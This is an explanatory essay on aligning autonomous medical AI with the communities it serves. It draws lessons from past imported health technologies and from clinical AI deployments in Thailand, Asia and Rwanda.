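# Aligning autonomous medical AI with communities unlike its designers

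## How medical AI can fit or misfit a community

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of diagnosing, advising or treating patients. Most medical chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Companies in a few rich cities build the leading models. Health ministries, charities and patients now use them in places whose diseases, clinics, languages and ways of making decisions differ from those the designers know. Advice that works well in Boston can be useless or harmful in these places.

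Aligning such a system with a community means making it pursue what the people it treats want from their care, under the conditions they live in. A community here means the people a system will serve who share a place, a language or institutions. Members of a community still disagree with one another. Families argue over whether to tell a grandmother that she is dying, and people across a village disagree about many more things.

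### Degrees of autonomy

The least autonomous medical AI, usually called decision support, advises a clinician, who makes the final decision. HEP Assist, in Ethiopia, works this way. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health workers in Africa, built it with the Ethiopian Ministry of Health and trained it only on the ministry's protocols. A community health worker, who treats her neighbours at home or in a small health post, might see a child whose symptoms fit both malaria and pneumonia. She phones a call centre, where a clinical supervisor consults the tool and talks her through the choice, so two people weigh the advice before the child is treated. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used the service in over 6,700 consultations. The trials at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, also tested decision support.

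Other systems advise patients directly. Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service texts AI-powered advice to mothers, who decide for themselves whether to walk to the clinic. The service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by 20 November 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*.

The most autonomous systems prescribe, order tests or refer patients without prior approval. Utah began moving towards this in stages in October 2026, with a pilot of AI prescriptions for acne. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) calls this level of autonomy "human out of the loop", meaning that the system makes clinical decisions with little or no real-time human oversight. It cites the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives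 that would recognise AI systems as practitioners able to prescribe.

An autonomous medical AI takes a patient's history, advises, prescribes or refers without a clinician approving each step. A decision-support tool can easily become autonomous by degrees. For example, Last Mile Health next plans to give HEP Assist directly to at least 1,800 community health workers, with no call agent in between. The tool would still be decision support, but one person would weigh its advice instead of two.

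### Facts, health systems and values

Medical advice can misfit a community because it gets local facts wrong, such as which diseases are common or which drugs the pharmacy sells. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the World Economic Forum that malaria makes up around 70% of the cases the country's community health workers see each year. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's questions pick up 90% of malaria cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. Where 70% of patients have malaria, about 95 of every 100 people it flags have the disease. In a city where one patient in 1,000 has malaria, fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags do. A designer who tuned the system for the city would sensibly make it ignore the flag, but in a Rwandan village the same setting would leave children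 with malaria untreated.

Medical AI can also misfit a community's health system if its advice overlooks cost, distance or referral. A patient told to "get a chest X-ray today and bring the result back" can do so only if the machine works and they can pay the bus fare, and the result is of lasting use only if the clinic keeps records. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned at the same forum that many African primary care facilities lack internet access and some lack electricity. The people worst served by such clinics also appear least in the data. In Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), two researchers on southern Africa argue that a seemingly objective measure of medical need may instead reflect who can reach a clinic. They recommend testing a tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, since it may detect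 a disease reliably in one population and miss it in another.

Medical AI can also fit or misfit a community's values about who decides, who is told, and what counts as a benefit. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has run out of standard treatments and clearly wants aggressive therapy whatever the odds. In one version, the AI managing the case has access to this preference but recommends palliative care, because a third round of treatment would add little life and much toxicity. In the other, the AI gives the treatment, and the patient declines fast and dies of it. The medical facts are the same in both versions, but they differ in how much weight the patient's choice gets against the harm it may do.

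A medical AI can get the medical facts and the local health system right and still fail on values. Josephine, an invented patient, is a 62-year-old widow who farms two hours from the nearest town. She describes months of bleeding and pain to a health chatbot on her phone. The chatbot suspects cervical cancer and sends her for a biopsy, which confirms it. It then makes a plan that no local doctor would fault, finding a hospital with the right equipment, checking that her insurance covers the treatment, and giving her the bus times and fare.

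But the diagnosis arrives as a text message with her odds of survival, and Josephine, who reads poorly, has her grandson read her messages aloud. She would have chosen to hear it from a person, with her sister beside her. The treatment plan keeps her in the capital for six weeks at planting time. The system ranks plans by expected years of life, but she would have given up some of those years for a shorter course nearer home. Somebody had to ask her about these preferences, because no medical textbook contains them.

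### What a nurse corrects, and what she gets wrong

Things probably go better for Josephine with a nurse between her and the chatbot. The nurse reads the result on her own screen, sends the grandson out to play, and asks who ought to be in the room. When a recommended drug is out of stock, she substitutes another. She knows which families cannot pay the fare. She may not think of this as correcting the AI, and she is unlikely to write it down, so a developer who later reads the log finds a recommendation and a patient who started treatment, but no sign that the advice needed correcting.

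Removing the nurse removes her repairs, but also her mistakes, which are not rare. Last Mile Health built its Ethiopian tool because studies had found that health workers managed only about a third of cases correctly at community level. Health workers also can't be relied on to catch an AI tool's errors. Last Mile Health cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries. It found that 80% already used AI tools in their daily work, half had received no training in them or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override a recommendation.

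Whether removing the nurse harms patients depends on three quantities: the share of cases in which the system's advice does not fit (m), the share of those misfits that she catches (c), and the share of good advice that she spoils (e). Patients get bad advice in m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × e of cases with her and in m of cases without her, so removing her does harm whenever m × c is larger than (1 − m) × e. If the system misfits in 20% of cases, and she catches half of those and spoils 5% of the rest, patients get bad advice 14% of the time with her and 20% without. If the system misfits in only 5% of cases and her rates stay the same, patients get bad advice about 7% of the time with her and 5% without, so removing her helps.

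This is the serious argument for autonomy, and it gets stronger as the models improve. It is stronger still where there is no nurse to remove. Sands described mobile clinics that screen Sudanese refugees in Chad for tuberculosis. The camps had no radiologists, so without software nobody would have read the X-rays. The argument's weak point is the measurement of m, which has to include every misfit of facts, health system and values. A developer who counts only wrong diagnoses will underestimate m and remove the nurse too soon. This mistake is easier to make because the nurse fixes misfits without recording them, so they don't show while she is at work.

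### Why better diagnosis does not settle the matter

AI is now very good at diagnosis itself. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. The system runs a panel of AI "doctors" that each propose a diagnosis, then order tests, debate and check before settling on an answer, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The researchers gave it 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in a simulation where it had to request each piece of evidence. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, and the physicians scored 47%.

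The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams who normally take such hard cases. It used simulated cases and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a further study at a Boston hospital, where real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The emergency cases came from American hospitals, so even the factual part of the result may not apply to a clinic in rural Rwanda where most patients have malaria. The MAI-DxO researchers did estimate the cost of the tests that the system ordered, and a cheaper version still scored 81% on the hard cases. That estimate is relevant to the health system, but it does not help a patient whose district has no scanner.

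The benchmark score does not account for values, and it is hard to see how it could. Each case has an expected diagnosis that does not depend on who the patient is, but there is no such answer to whether Josephine's sister should be in the room.

A system this capable will learn much of the rest too. With the ministry's drug list, the local disease surveys and the bus timetable, a strong model should make fewer errors of fact and logistics than most newcomers to the district. It may also become very good at asking people what they want, but it would still depend on their answers. Josephine knows her own preferences, and perhaps her sister does too. A model with no way of finding them out will guess from whatever it knows about people like her. A better model will guess better, but on a question like this one its guess is still a poor substitute for her answer.

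### Horizon1000

The best-known attempt to bring LLMs into African primary care is Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 with a commitment of $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) sets a goal of reaching 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The project starts in Rwanda, and Bill Gates said that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria would follow.

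Gates describes the programme's AI as support for health workers, but it would also advise patients directly. GeekWire (2026) listed its tasks as patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and trusted medical information in local languages, all in line with national clinical guidelines. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates promised that the tools "will support health workers, not replace them", but also wrote that they would go into people's homes. At the World Economic Forum he said that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor", which would pass on a summary when they went to a clinic. Some uses therefore give the AI more autonomy than others, and anyone judging the programme should ask, for each tool, whether a health worker sees the advice before the patient does.

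The argument for introducing medical AI quickly is the shortage of health workers. Rwanda has one per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four. Bill Gates estimates that closing this gap would take 180 years at the present pace. In July 2026 he argued in Rwanda that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries had benefited would deepen health inequalities, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). His foundation has since promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, conceded that AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026).

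Progress on the ground is harder to confirm. In late July 2026, the programme was starting with a pilot in Rwanda and the 1,000 clinics were still a plan, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). In November, the foundation's overview of its AI work, *AI for Equity*, still linked to the launch announcement and gave no number of clinics reached.

### Practice, values and paternalism

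Ingabire told the forum that AI models for Rwanda "need to be trained on our own data". This clearly makes sense for facts, since Rwandan records show how common malaria is in Rwanda and American ones do not. But clinic records also reflect local practice, which is what clinicians and patients in a place now do, whether or not they approve of it. Local values are what people there endorse on reflection, and they may conflict with the practice. If nurses in a district scold unmarried girls who ask for contraception, a model trained on their notes may learn to scold them too.

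Something similar has happened in the United States. Researchers writing for Gavi cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for additional care, using past healthcare spending as its measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable needs. Because the algorithm had accurately learned this local practice, it gave Black patients lower risk scores, which made them less likely to get the extra help.

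Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for that person's supposed good. The AI that refuses the cancer patient's request is an obvious example. A less obvious one is a system that gives Josephine's son bad news before it tells her, because its designers have read that families in her district prefer to hear such news first. The designers may regard this as respect for her culture, but if she wanted to hear the news herself, they have bypassed her choice.

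No community has a single set of values, so a society's general outlook is a poor guide to any one patient. Bisson and colleagues observe that some societies emphasise communal welfare while others put individual autonomy first, which may hold as a broad tendency. But Josephine's neighbour, who speaks the same language, goes to the same church and has the same disease as Josephine, wants to be told everything immediately and in private, and she does not want her family to find out until she has decided what to do.

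## What earlier imported health technologies show

Aid agencies and charities took health technologies to unfamiliar places long before medical AI, and researchers have since measured how some of them turned out. The designers of donated hospital machines, tube wells, cookstoves and a home-made drink for diarrhoea faced much the same difficulty as the designers of a chatbot for Rwanda. They had to guess how people unlike themselves lived, and the results depended a lot on how soon they noticed a wrong guess.

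### Donated hospital equipment

Donors of medical equipment want to help hospitals diagnose and treat more patients, but they tend to assume that equipment that works in their own hospital will work in another, even though it may need steady electricity, spare parts, disposable supplies, a trained user and a technician. In some low-income countries, donations make up 80% of the supply of medical devices, according to *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*.

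*A framework for the management of donated medical devices* reports that every hospital its researchers visited in Ghana had "white elephants", donated devices that the hospital could not use. A laboratory technician described a chemistry analyser that stood idle because nobody knew how to operate it, although it had more capacity than the one in use. Other machines had sat in the store for more than five years. Some donors had come on short medical missions and left their devices behind without checking whether the hospital had the money or staff to run them.

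Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Cordero, Murray and Nkumbe (2010), in *Donations*, repeat a figure from World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines that 70% or more of donated equipment is not in use. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* reports that only 10–30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational. Other papers claim that up to 96% of medical equipment in developing countries is out of service.

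Hospital inventories do not support the highest of these figures. Of 112,040 pieces of medical equipment inventoried in more than a dozen countries between 1986 and 2010, 42,925 (about 38%) were out of service. The share ranged from less than 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela, and by type of equipment from 32% for anaesthesia machines to 47% for X-ray machines.

Hospitals may leave broken machines off their inventories, which would make the true share of broken machines higher than reported. The published totals also combine donated and purchased equipment, so they cannot show how much of the donated equipment is broken, although *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries* gives 40% as the figure for donated equipment.

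The failure rate matters to anyone deciding whether to accept a donation. If 90% of donated machines failed, a health ministry might do best to refuse them. If 40% fail, a shipment of 100 blood pressure gauges leaves about 60 that work, which is well worth having. But a hospital that receives a single X-ray machine has a 40% chance of getting one that doesn't work and has to be disposed of.

The inventories list reasons for the failures but not how common each one was. Hospitals lacked spare parts and disposable supplies and rarely kept to maintenance schedules, and many users had never learnt to handle the machines. Administrators and donors often chose equipment without technical advice. Many of the breakdowns were minor. Engineers who examined about 3,000 out-of-service machines found they could return 66% to service using local materials and less than $50.

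Rwanda's experience shows how a lack of trained technicians can leave medical equipment out of service. Before 2009, its hospital technicians handled only electrical and plumbing problems, Scientific American reports, and when a medical machine broke, the hospital would ask another organisation for a new one. Then the charity Engineering World Health began training technicians to manage and repair the equipment. Researchers who followed the training say the amount of out-of-service equipment fell by almost half. Other changes may have contributed, but the fall is consistent with how cheap most repairs turned out to be.

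A visit before shipping would have caught many of these problems. The donor could have checked the voltage, asked who would repair the machine, and found out where the hospital would buy parts. A second visit a year later would have shown whether anyone was using the machine, which a donor can't learn from counting shipments.

### Tube wells in Bangladesh

In the 1970s many infants and children in Bangladesh fell ill from bacteria in pond water. The United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF) worked with the government to install tube wells, narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top. The planners presumed that groundwater would be safe. Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000) explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* that the planners did not test it for arsenic because standard water tests at the time did not include it.

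The project succeeded by its own measure. Private firms adopted the technology and installed millions more wells. In 1997 UNICEF reported that Bangladesh had already passed the goal of giving 80% of its people access to "safe" drinking water by 2000.

But much of the water contained arsenic, and Smith and colleagues call the contamination "the largest poisoning of a population in history". In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 samples across 41 districts and found that 35% exceeded 50 micrograms per litre, the legal limit in Bangladesh and five times WHO's recommended maximum. It estimated that about 21 million people, roughly one in six Bangladeshis, were drinking water above the legal limit. Evidence from other countries suggests that one in ten people who drink water with 500 micrograms per litre may eventually die of cancer caused by the arsenic.

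The harm was easy to miss because it came slowly. Skin lesions typically appear about ten years after a person starts drinking arsenic-contaminated water, and cancers take more than 20. K. C. Saha, a doctor in Calcutta, identified the first skin cases in 1983, in patients from West Bengal, India. By 1987 the known cases included several patients from Bangladesh, but nobody confirmed arsenic in Bangladeshi wells until 1993.

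Testing each new well would have caught the problem before anyone drank the water, but only if someone had thought to test for arsenic. Testing a few wells per district would not have been enough. The 1998 survey found excess arsenic in only 4% of its samples from Nawabganj district, while another study found it in 29% of the 294 wells it tested in one village there.

The other useful check was to follow the health of the people drinking the water. This would have worked more slowly, but nobody would have had to guess the cause in advance. The doctors who saw the strange skin lesions also needed a quick way to tell the people sinking the wells. A developer of medical AI will probably miss some hazards too, and will need to hear from clinicians whose patients have problems that nobody tested for.

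Moving people off the wells risks bringing back the diarrhoea the wells were there to prevent. Smith and colleagues advised closing highly contaminated wells once people had another source, such as a cleaner well nearby or filtered and chlorinated surface water. If a family goes back to an untreated pond, its members are again at risk of diarrhoea, especially the youngest children.

Whether leaving a well is worthwhile depends on how much arsenic it contains. At 50 micrograms per litre, the US National Research Council put the combined cancer risk at about one in 100. In a hypothetical case where going back to the pond killed two more children in every 100, leaving that well would cause more deaths than it prevented, and they would come decades earlier. At 500 micrograms per litre, where about ten in 100 may die of cancer, leaving would be better even if the pond were the only alternative.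 A campaign that measured only arsenic would count both moves as successes.

Smith and colleagues also argue that delaying action to do thorough research can be a mistake, since each further day of drinking contaminated water adds to the risk. They prefer rough field kits, which give an immediate answer, over laboratory tests, which are more sensitive but slower.

They were just as wary of partial fixes. A treatment that halves the arsenic in a family's water for two years spares them one year's worth of exposure. If the effort spent on it delays clean water by a year, the extra year of exposure cancels that benefit.

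### Cookstoves in Orissa

People did at least use the tube wells. Gram Vikas, a charity in the Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha), wanted to protect families from cooking smoke with an improved mud stove that had an enclosed flame and a chimney. In the laboratory, the stove produced less smoke and burned less wood. It cost about $12.50, and each household paid about 75 cents of that and supplied mud and labour.

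The laboratory result would hold in a village only if families cooked most meals on the new stove, cleared the chimney, mended cracks and covered the second opening when using only one pot. Gram Vikas knew this, so it ran training sessions and paid a promoter in each village to encourage proper use. About 86% of the first households to get stoves reported some training.

Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested the stoves with 2,575 households in 44 villages in *Up in Smoke*. A public lottery in each village decided which households got a stove first, so the researchers could compare winners with similar households that were still waiting. They followed families for up to four years and measured the carbon monoxide in their breath, which shows how much smoke a person has recently inhaled. The table gives the difference between households that had won a stove and those that had not.

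| Year after construction | Owned the new stove (percentage points) | Meals per week on a clean stove in good condition | Carbon monoxide in main cook's breath (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65 | +3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | +67 | +3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +44 | +1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | +72 | +4.0 | +0.10 |

Families cooked about 14 meals a week, and even in the first year the stove offer moved only a quarter of those meals to a clean stove. The main cook's carbon monoxide reading fell by 7.5% that year, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. In later years the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Children's readings showed no significant change in any year.

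The researchers also found no improvement in health. Of 30 estimates for outcomes such as coughs and lung function, three were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce, and all three pointed towards worse health. Households with the new stoves used as much wood as the others and made about 2.4 more stove repairs a year.

Losses at each step added up. Winning the lottery made a household 62 percentage points more likely to have the new stove, but only 36 points more likely to have one in good condition. Of those who had one in good condition, about 60% said they used it properly. Multiplying 36% by 60% suggests that only about 22 in every 100 stove offers led to a stove that was in good condition and used properly. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot if some patients can't open it, others misread its advice, and others can't afford to follow it.

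But low use may not be the whole explanation. In the fourth year Gram Vikas repaired many stoves and use rose again, but the smoke in people's breath did not fall. In an earlier trial in Guatemala, fieldworkers inspected more expensive stoves every week and arranged repairs. Women's carbon monoxide exposure fell by about 60%, but their lung function did not measurably improve, and the trial found no statistically significant fall in doctor-diagnosed pneumonia among children. So the Orissa stoves might have done little for health even with perfect use, though Hanna and colleagues say their trial cannot settle this.

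The families may also have made a reasonable choice. The researchers think it plausible that many households judged the new stove's benefits too small to justify the space it took up and the extra upkeep. Among owners who would recommend the stove, 63% mentioned less smoke and 49% liked having room for two pots, but only 5% mentioned their own health, the benefit Gram Vikas had designed the project around.

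A satisfaction survey would have missed all of this, since 89% of owners said they would recommend the stove. More than 60% of households believed it used less wood, though it did not. Some may have been polite to people they associated with the charity, and patients who rate a free health chatbot may do the same.

Hanna and colleagues caught the problem by measuring smoke and health in people's homes for several years. They say that if they had stopped after the first year, they would have projected that year's benefit several years forward. Asking families what they would give up for a less smoky kitchen might have revealed the problem before Gram Vikas built any stoves.

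### Oral rehydration in Bangladesh

Diarrhoea kills mainly through dehydration, and a drink of water, sugar and salt can prevent many of these deaths. In 1980 the Bangladeshi development organisation BRAC set out to teach mothers across the country to make the drink at home. According to BRAC's *DNA at work* (2025), WHO and other global health bodies said it was impossible to teach rural parents to mix it safely. They had reason to worry, because too much salt in the drink can kill a child.

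BRAC had first tried handing out ready-made packets, but getting them to the villages proved difficult. Its researchers then worked out a recipe from things households already had, so mothers needed no special spoon or outside supplies. They mixed a three-finger pinch of *lobon* (table salt) and two scoops of *gur* (unrefined brown sugar) into half a *seer* of water, a familiar local measure of a little under half a litre.

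A female worker visited each household and taught one woman for 20 to 25 minutes. She showed the woman how to make the drink, then asked her to make it herself. The lesson included "Ten Points to Remember" about treating diarrhoea.

About a month later, BRAC's monitors visited a tenth of the households. They asked each woman about the ten points and took a sample of her solution for analysis. *Evaluation of a Community Based Oral Rehydration Programme in Rural Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, 1986) describes how the teacher's pay depended on the result. She earned four taka for each woman who remembered all ten points and made the drink correctly, two taka for seven to nine points, and one taka for fewer. She earned nothing for a woman who could not make the drink correctly.

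Early results showed that some women swapped the quantities, using two pinches of salt and one scoop of sugar, which made the drink too salty. To prevent this, BRAC changed the recipe to one pinch of salt and one fistful of sugar. It also cut the lesson from ten points to seven because women found some of them hard to remember.

The teaching worked. In the first nationwide phase, from 1980 to 1983, BRAC reached nearly 2.5 million households for about 70 US cents each. Nearly 90% of the women's samples from this phase had a safe and effective salt concentration, and very few were dangerous. *Educating for Health* also concludes that tying pay to results worked, and reports that the programme reached 12 million households in ten years. Some caution is warranted because monitors might have favoured their fellow workers, and BRAC sacked several monitors. But smaller independent studies found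 similar results.

The pay scheme rewarded teachers for how well mothers remembered the lesson and could mix the drink, and both improved. But one month after the lesson, households used it in only about 17% of cases of diarrhoea. BRAC found this gap because it also surveyed how many people used the drink.

BRAC responded by staying longer in some places. From its second phase, which began in October 1983, it chose about one in ten unions (groups of villages) for a "concentrated reinforcement programme". A team lived in each union for six months, treated patients with the drink and encouraged local health practitioners to do the same. By the end of 1984, BRAC had done this in 52 unions. The reinforcement took about a quarter of the whole programme's spending for a tenth of its area, and Chowdhury still regarded it as an experiment.

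In 1984 Chowdhury, who worked for BRAC, also spent time in two villages to learn why people did not use the drink. He found that they recognised four illnesses that a doctor would call diarrhoea. *Dud haga* came from a mother's milk, and many thought it was a normal part of growing up. *Ajirno* was indigestion, and *amasha* was a disease with mucus in the stool. The villagers used the word "diarrhoea" only for the fourth, a severe, cholera-like illness. BRAC's teachers had told them to take the drink for diarrhoea, so most of those who did not use it said they had not had diarrhoea.

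There were other reasons too. Some households had no *gur*, and some people had tried the drink and found it did not stop the diarrhoea. Local practitioners told Chowdhury that they recommended it, but their patients said otherwise. One teacher asked why a doctor would suggest a remedy that was bad for his business.

These findings come from only two villages, and Chowdhury's presence seems to have affected them. Reported use rose from 17% to nearly 30% during his stay, apparently because the villagers increasingly saw his team as people from BRAC. But BRAC could have discovered the misunderstanding over the word "diarrhoea" with a few weeks of interviews before it taught over two million households. Chowdhury and Vaughan (1988), in *Perception of Diarrhoea and the use of a homemade oral rehydration solution*, observe that planners often neglect such research. A chatbot that asks a mother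 whether her child has "diarrhoea" could make the same mistake even if its Bengali were fluent.

By 1991 BRAC's programme had taught more than 13 million mothers, and its researchers were still looking for a drink that people would use. *Oral rehydration therapy* (Chowdhury, Karim and colleagues, 1991) compared how acceptable people found the sugar drink and one made from cereal.

Oral rehydration solution did eventually become common in Bangladesh, where almost 80% of households now use it, according to the consultancy Bridgespan. Diarrhoea's share of deaths among children under five there fell from 20% to 2% by 2011. BRAC's teaching probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much, because packets, cleaner water and better nutrition may also have contributed. Elsewhere in rural Bangladesh, child deaths from acute watery diarrhoea did not fall over ten years under a programme that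 put packets in every home and made sure that everyone knew about them. GlobalDev reports that even now, people who know about the treatment do not always use it correctly or in time.

### A checklist, and what it cannot prove

Someone planning to bring medical AI to a new community could take these checks from the four cases:

1. Before delivery, visit the clinics that will use the system and find out who will power it, repair it and pay for it once the sponsor leaves.
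2. Before writing any questions or advice, ask local people what their words for illnesses mean.
3. Ask patients which benefits they want and what trouble they would accept to get them.
4. Measure what patients do and how their health changes, as well as what they know and whether they like the system.
5. Look for harms outside the project's goal, and give local clinicians a quick way to report cases that puzzle them.
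6. Keep measuring for years, including after the support team has gone.
7. Before withdrawing the system, find out what people will use in its place.

The list leaves out permission and consent, which were at issue in the polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria and the HPV vaccine project in India.

The four cases also do not prove that the checks work. People study these projects because of how they turned out, and cases chosen this way are weak evidence of how often a missing check does harm. Suppose 100 projects skip the visit to the clinic and 90 of them do well anyway. The ten failures would make persuasive case studies, and anyone who read only those would overestimate how much the visit matters.

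Hindsight also makes the missing check look obvious. An engineer sinking wells in 1975 could have tested for dozens of substances, but children were falling ill from pond water in the meantime. The cases do not show how many useful projects more checks would have delayed or stopped.

Only the cookstove trial compared randomly assigned groups, and it tested a stove, not a way of planning projects. BRAC used local measures, home visits and performance pay together, so we cannot tell from its success which mattered most. Software also differs from the earlier technologies. A developer can correct a chatbot overnight, which would be impossible with a million wells, but can also spread a new mistake just as fast. Researchers could get stronger evidence for the checklist by choosing medical AI projects before their results are known, randomly assigning some of them to use the checks, and comparing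 patient outcomes.

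## What happened when clinical AI was moved to new places

Clinical AI has already been moved to new places, much as stoves and hospital machines were. Google tried an eye-screening system in Thai clinics from 2018, IBM sold hospitals in Asia cancer advice shaped in New York, and the British company Babylon ran a phone service across Rwanda. All three began before LLM chatbots existed. The fullest recent evidence comes from Penda Health in Kenya, where researchers have tested an LLM during ordinary clinic visits.

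### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people who learn of the damage early can often keep their sight. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes but only 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of whom work in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and a confirmed result could take ten weeks. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that Google's system was meant to give a result in ten minutes and had reached 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

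In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses used the system. They visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

The system was trained on high-resolution photographs and did not grade pictures with blurs or dark patches. Nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, so the system rejected many of their pictures, about 20% according to Datamation's *What we learned from Google's healthcare AI mixed results*. At first the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable picture to an ophthalmologist. Someone with healthy eyes could therefore lose a day's wages and take a long bus ride because their picture was taken in a dim room.

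The software also ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload each picture, sometimes over slow connections. Datamation reports that screening fell to five patients an hour and that some people waited days for a diagnosis.

Some nurses responded by advising patients not to take part, because a referral meant a journey those patients would struggle to afford. The accuracy figure does not include that cost. The advice may have spared some patients an unnecessary journey over a blurred photograph, but a patient with real disease who stayed away could have gone blind. The nurses could not know which patients had the disease, because they gave this advice before the test.

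Google changed the referral rule during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the ungradable pictures alongside the patient's medical records, to check whether a referral was necessary. This spared people needless travel, missed work and worry. It also took up the time of the specialists whose workload the system was supposed to reduce.

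The system read eye images well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). Regional retina specialists read the same images, and the researchers compared both sets of readings with the consensus of other retina specialists. The system caught 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the people without it. About one in five of the patients the system flagged did not have the disease, compared with one in four for the specialists.

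Nearly a third of the patients got a referral for disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable picture. The accuracy figures do not measure how many of those 2,412 people reached a hospital or kept their sight. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020 that American and European approval rules focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require an AI to improve patients' outcomes.

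Google has since handed much of the deployment work to local firms. In October 2024 it announced that it had licensed the model to the Thai company Perceptra and to partners in India, with a plan for six million free screenings over ten years. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health is also studying wider use of AI. Its registered study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, compares AI screening with screening by health workers.

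### Watson for Oncology

When a doctor entered a cancer patient's details, IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, partly by choosing treatments for invented cases. Doctors who used it in other countries therefore got recommendations based on one hospital's judgement, although their drugs, insurance rules and patients were different.

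Hospitals that tried Watson mostly reported how often its advice matched that of their own doctors. In 2018, doctors in Bengaluru, India, reported agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A hospital in Incheon, South Korea, found only 49% agreement for colon cancer. A Chinese study published in 2019 found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. Differences in drug approval probably explain part of the stomach cancer result. Doctors in East Asia often prescribe S-1, a chemotherapy pill that American regulators have not approved, so a program trained in New York was unlikely to suggest it.

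The score also depends on what counts as agreement and when the doctors made their decisions. For 65 Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer, it was about 42% if only Watson's recommended treatments counted, and about 88% if the treatments it marked "for consideration" counted too. In Bengaluru, the doctors' original decisions matched Watson's advice in about 73% of cases. When they reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with it, without seeing its advice, agreement rose to 93%. Watson's answers were the same both times, but treatment had changed since the doctors first saw some of these patients.

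Even a carefully defined agreement score does not show whether the program or the local doctors are right. Suppose the doctors pick the better of two treatments for 80 of every 100 patients. A program that copies them agrees every time but gives 20 patients the worse treatment. It still scores higher than a program that always picks the better treatment, which agrees with the doctors only 80% of the time. But a low score is not a sign that a program is better than the doctors, since a program that has no information about the local pharmacy will also disagree with them.

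To find out who is right, researchers have to track the patients' outcomes, or at least ask independent specialists to judge both plans without knowing which came from the program. The agreement rate is more useful as a reason to investigate, and a hospital that sees a rate like 12% should read the disagreements one by one.

In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson for Oncology. IBM later stopped selling the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* describes the wider Watson health project as neither practical nor flexible enough at scale.

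### Babyl in Rwanda

Babyl opened in Rwanda in 2016 as the local arm of Babylon Health, a London company that promised to combine AI with remote doctors. A patient with a basic mobile phone dialled a short code, spoke to a nurse or doctor, and received any prescription as a code by text message. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement that tied the service to the community health insurance most Rwandans have. By 2023 more than 2.5 million of the country's about 14 million people had registered.

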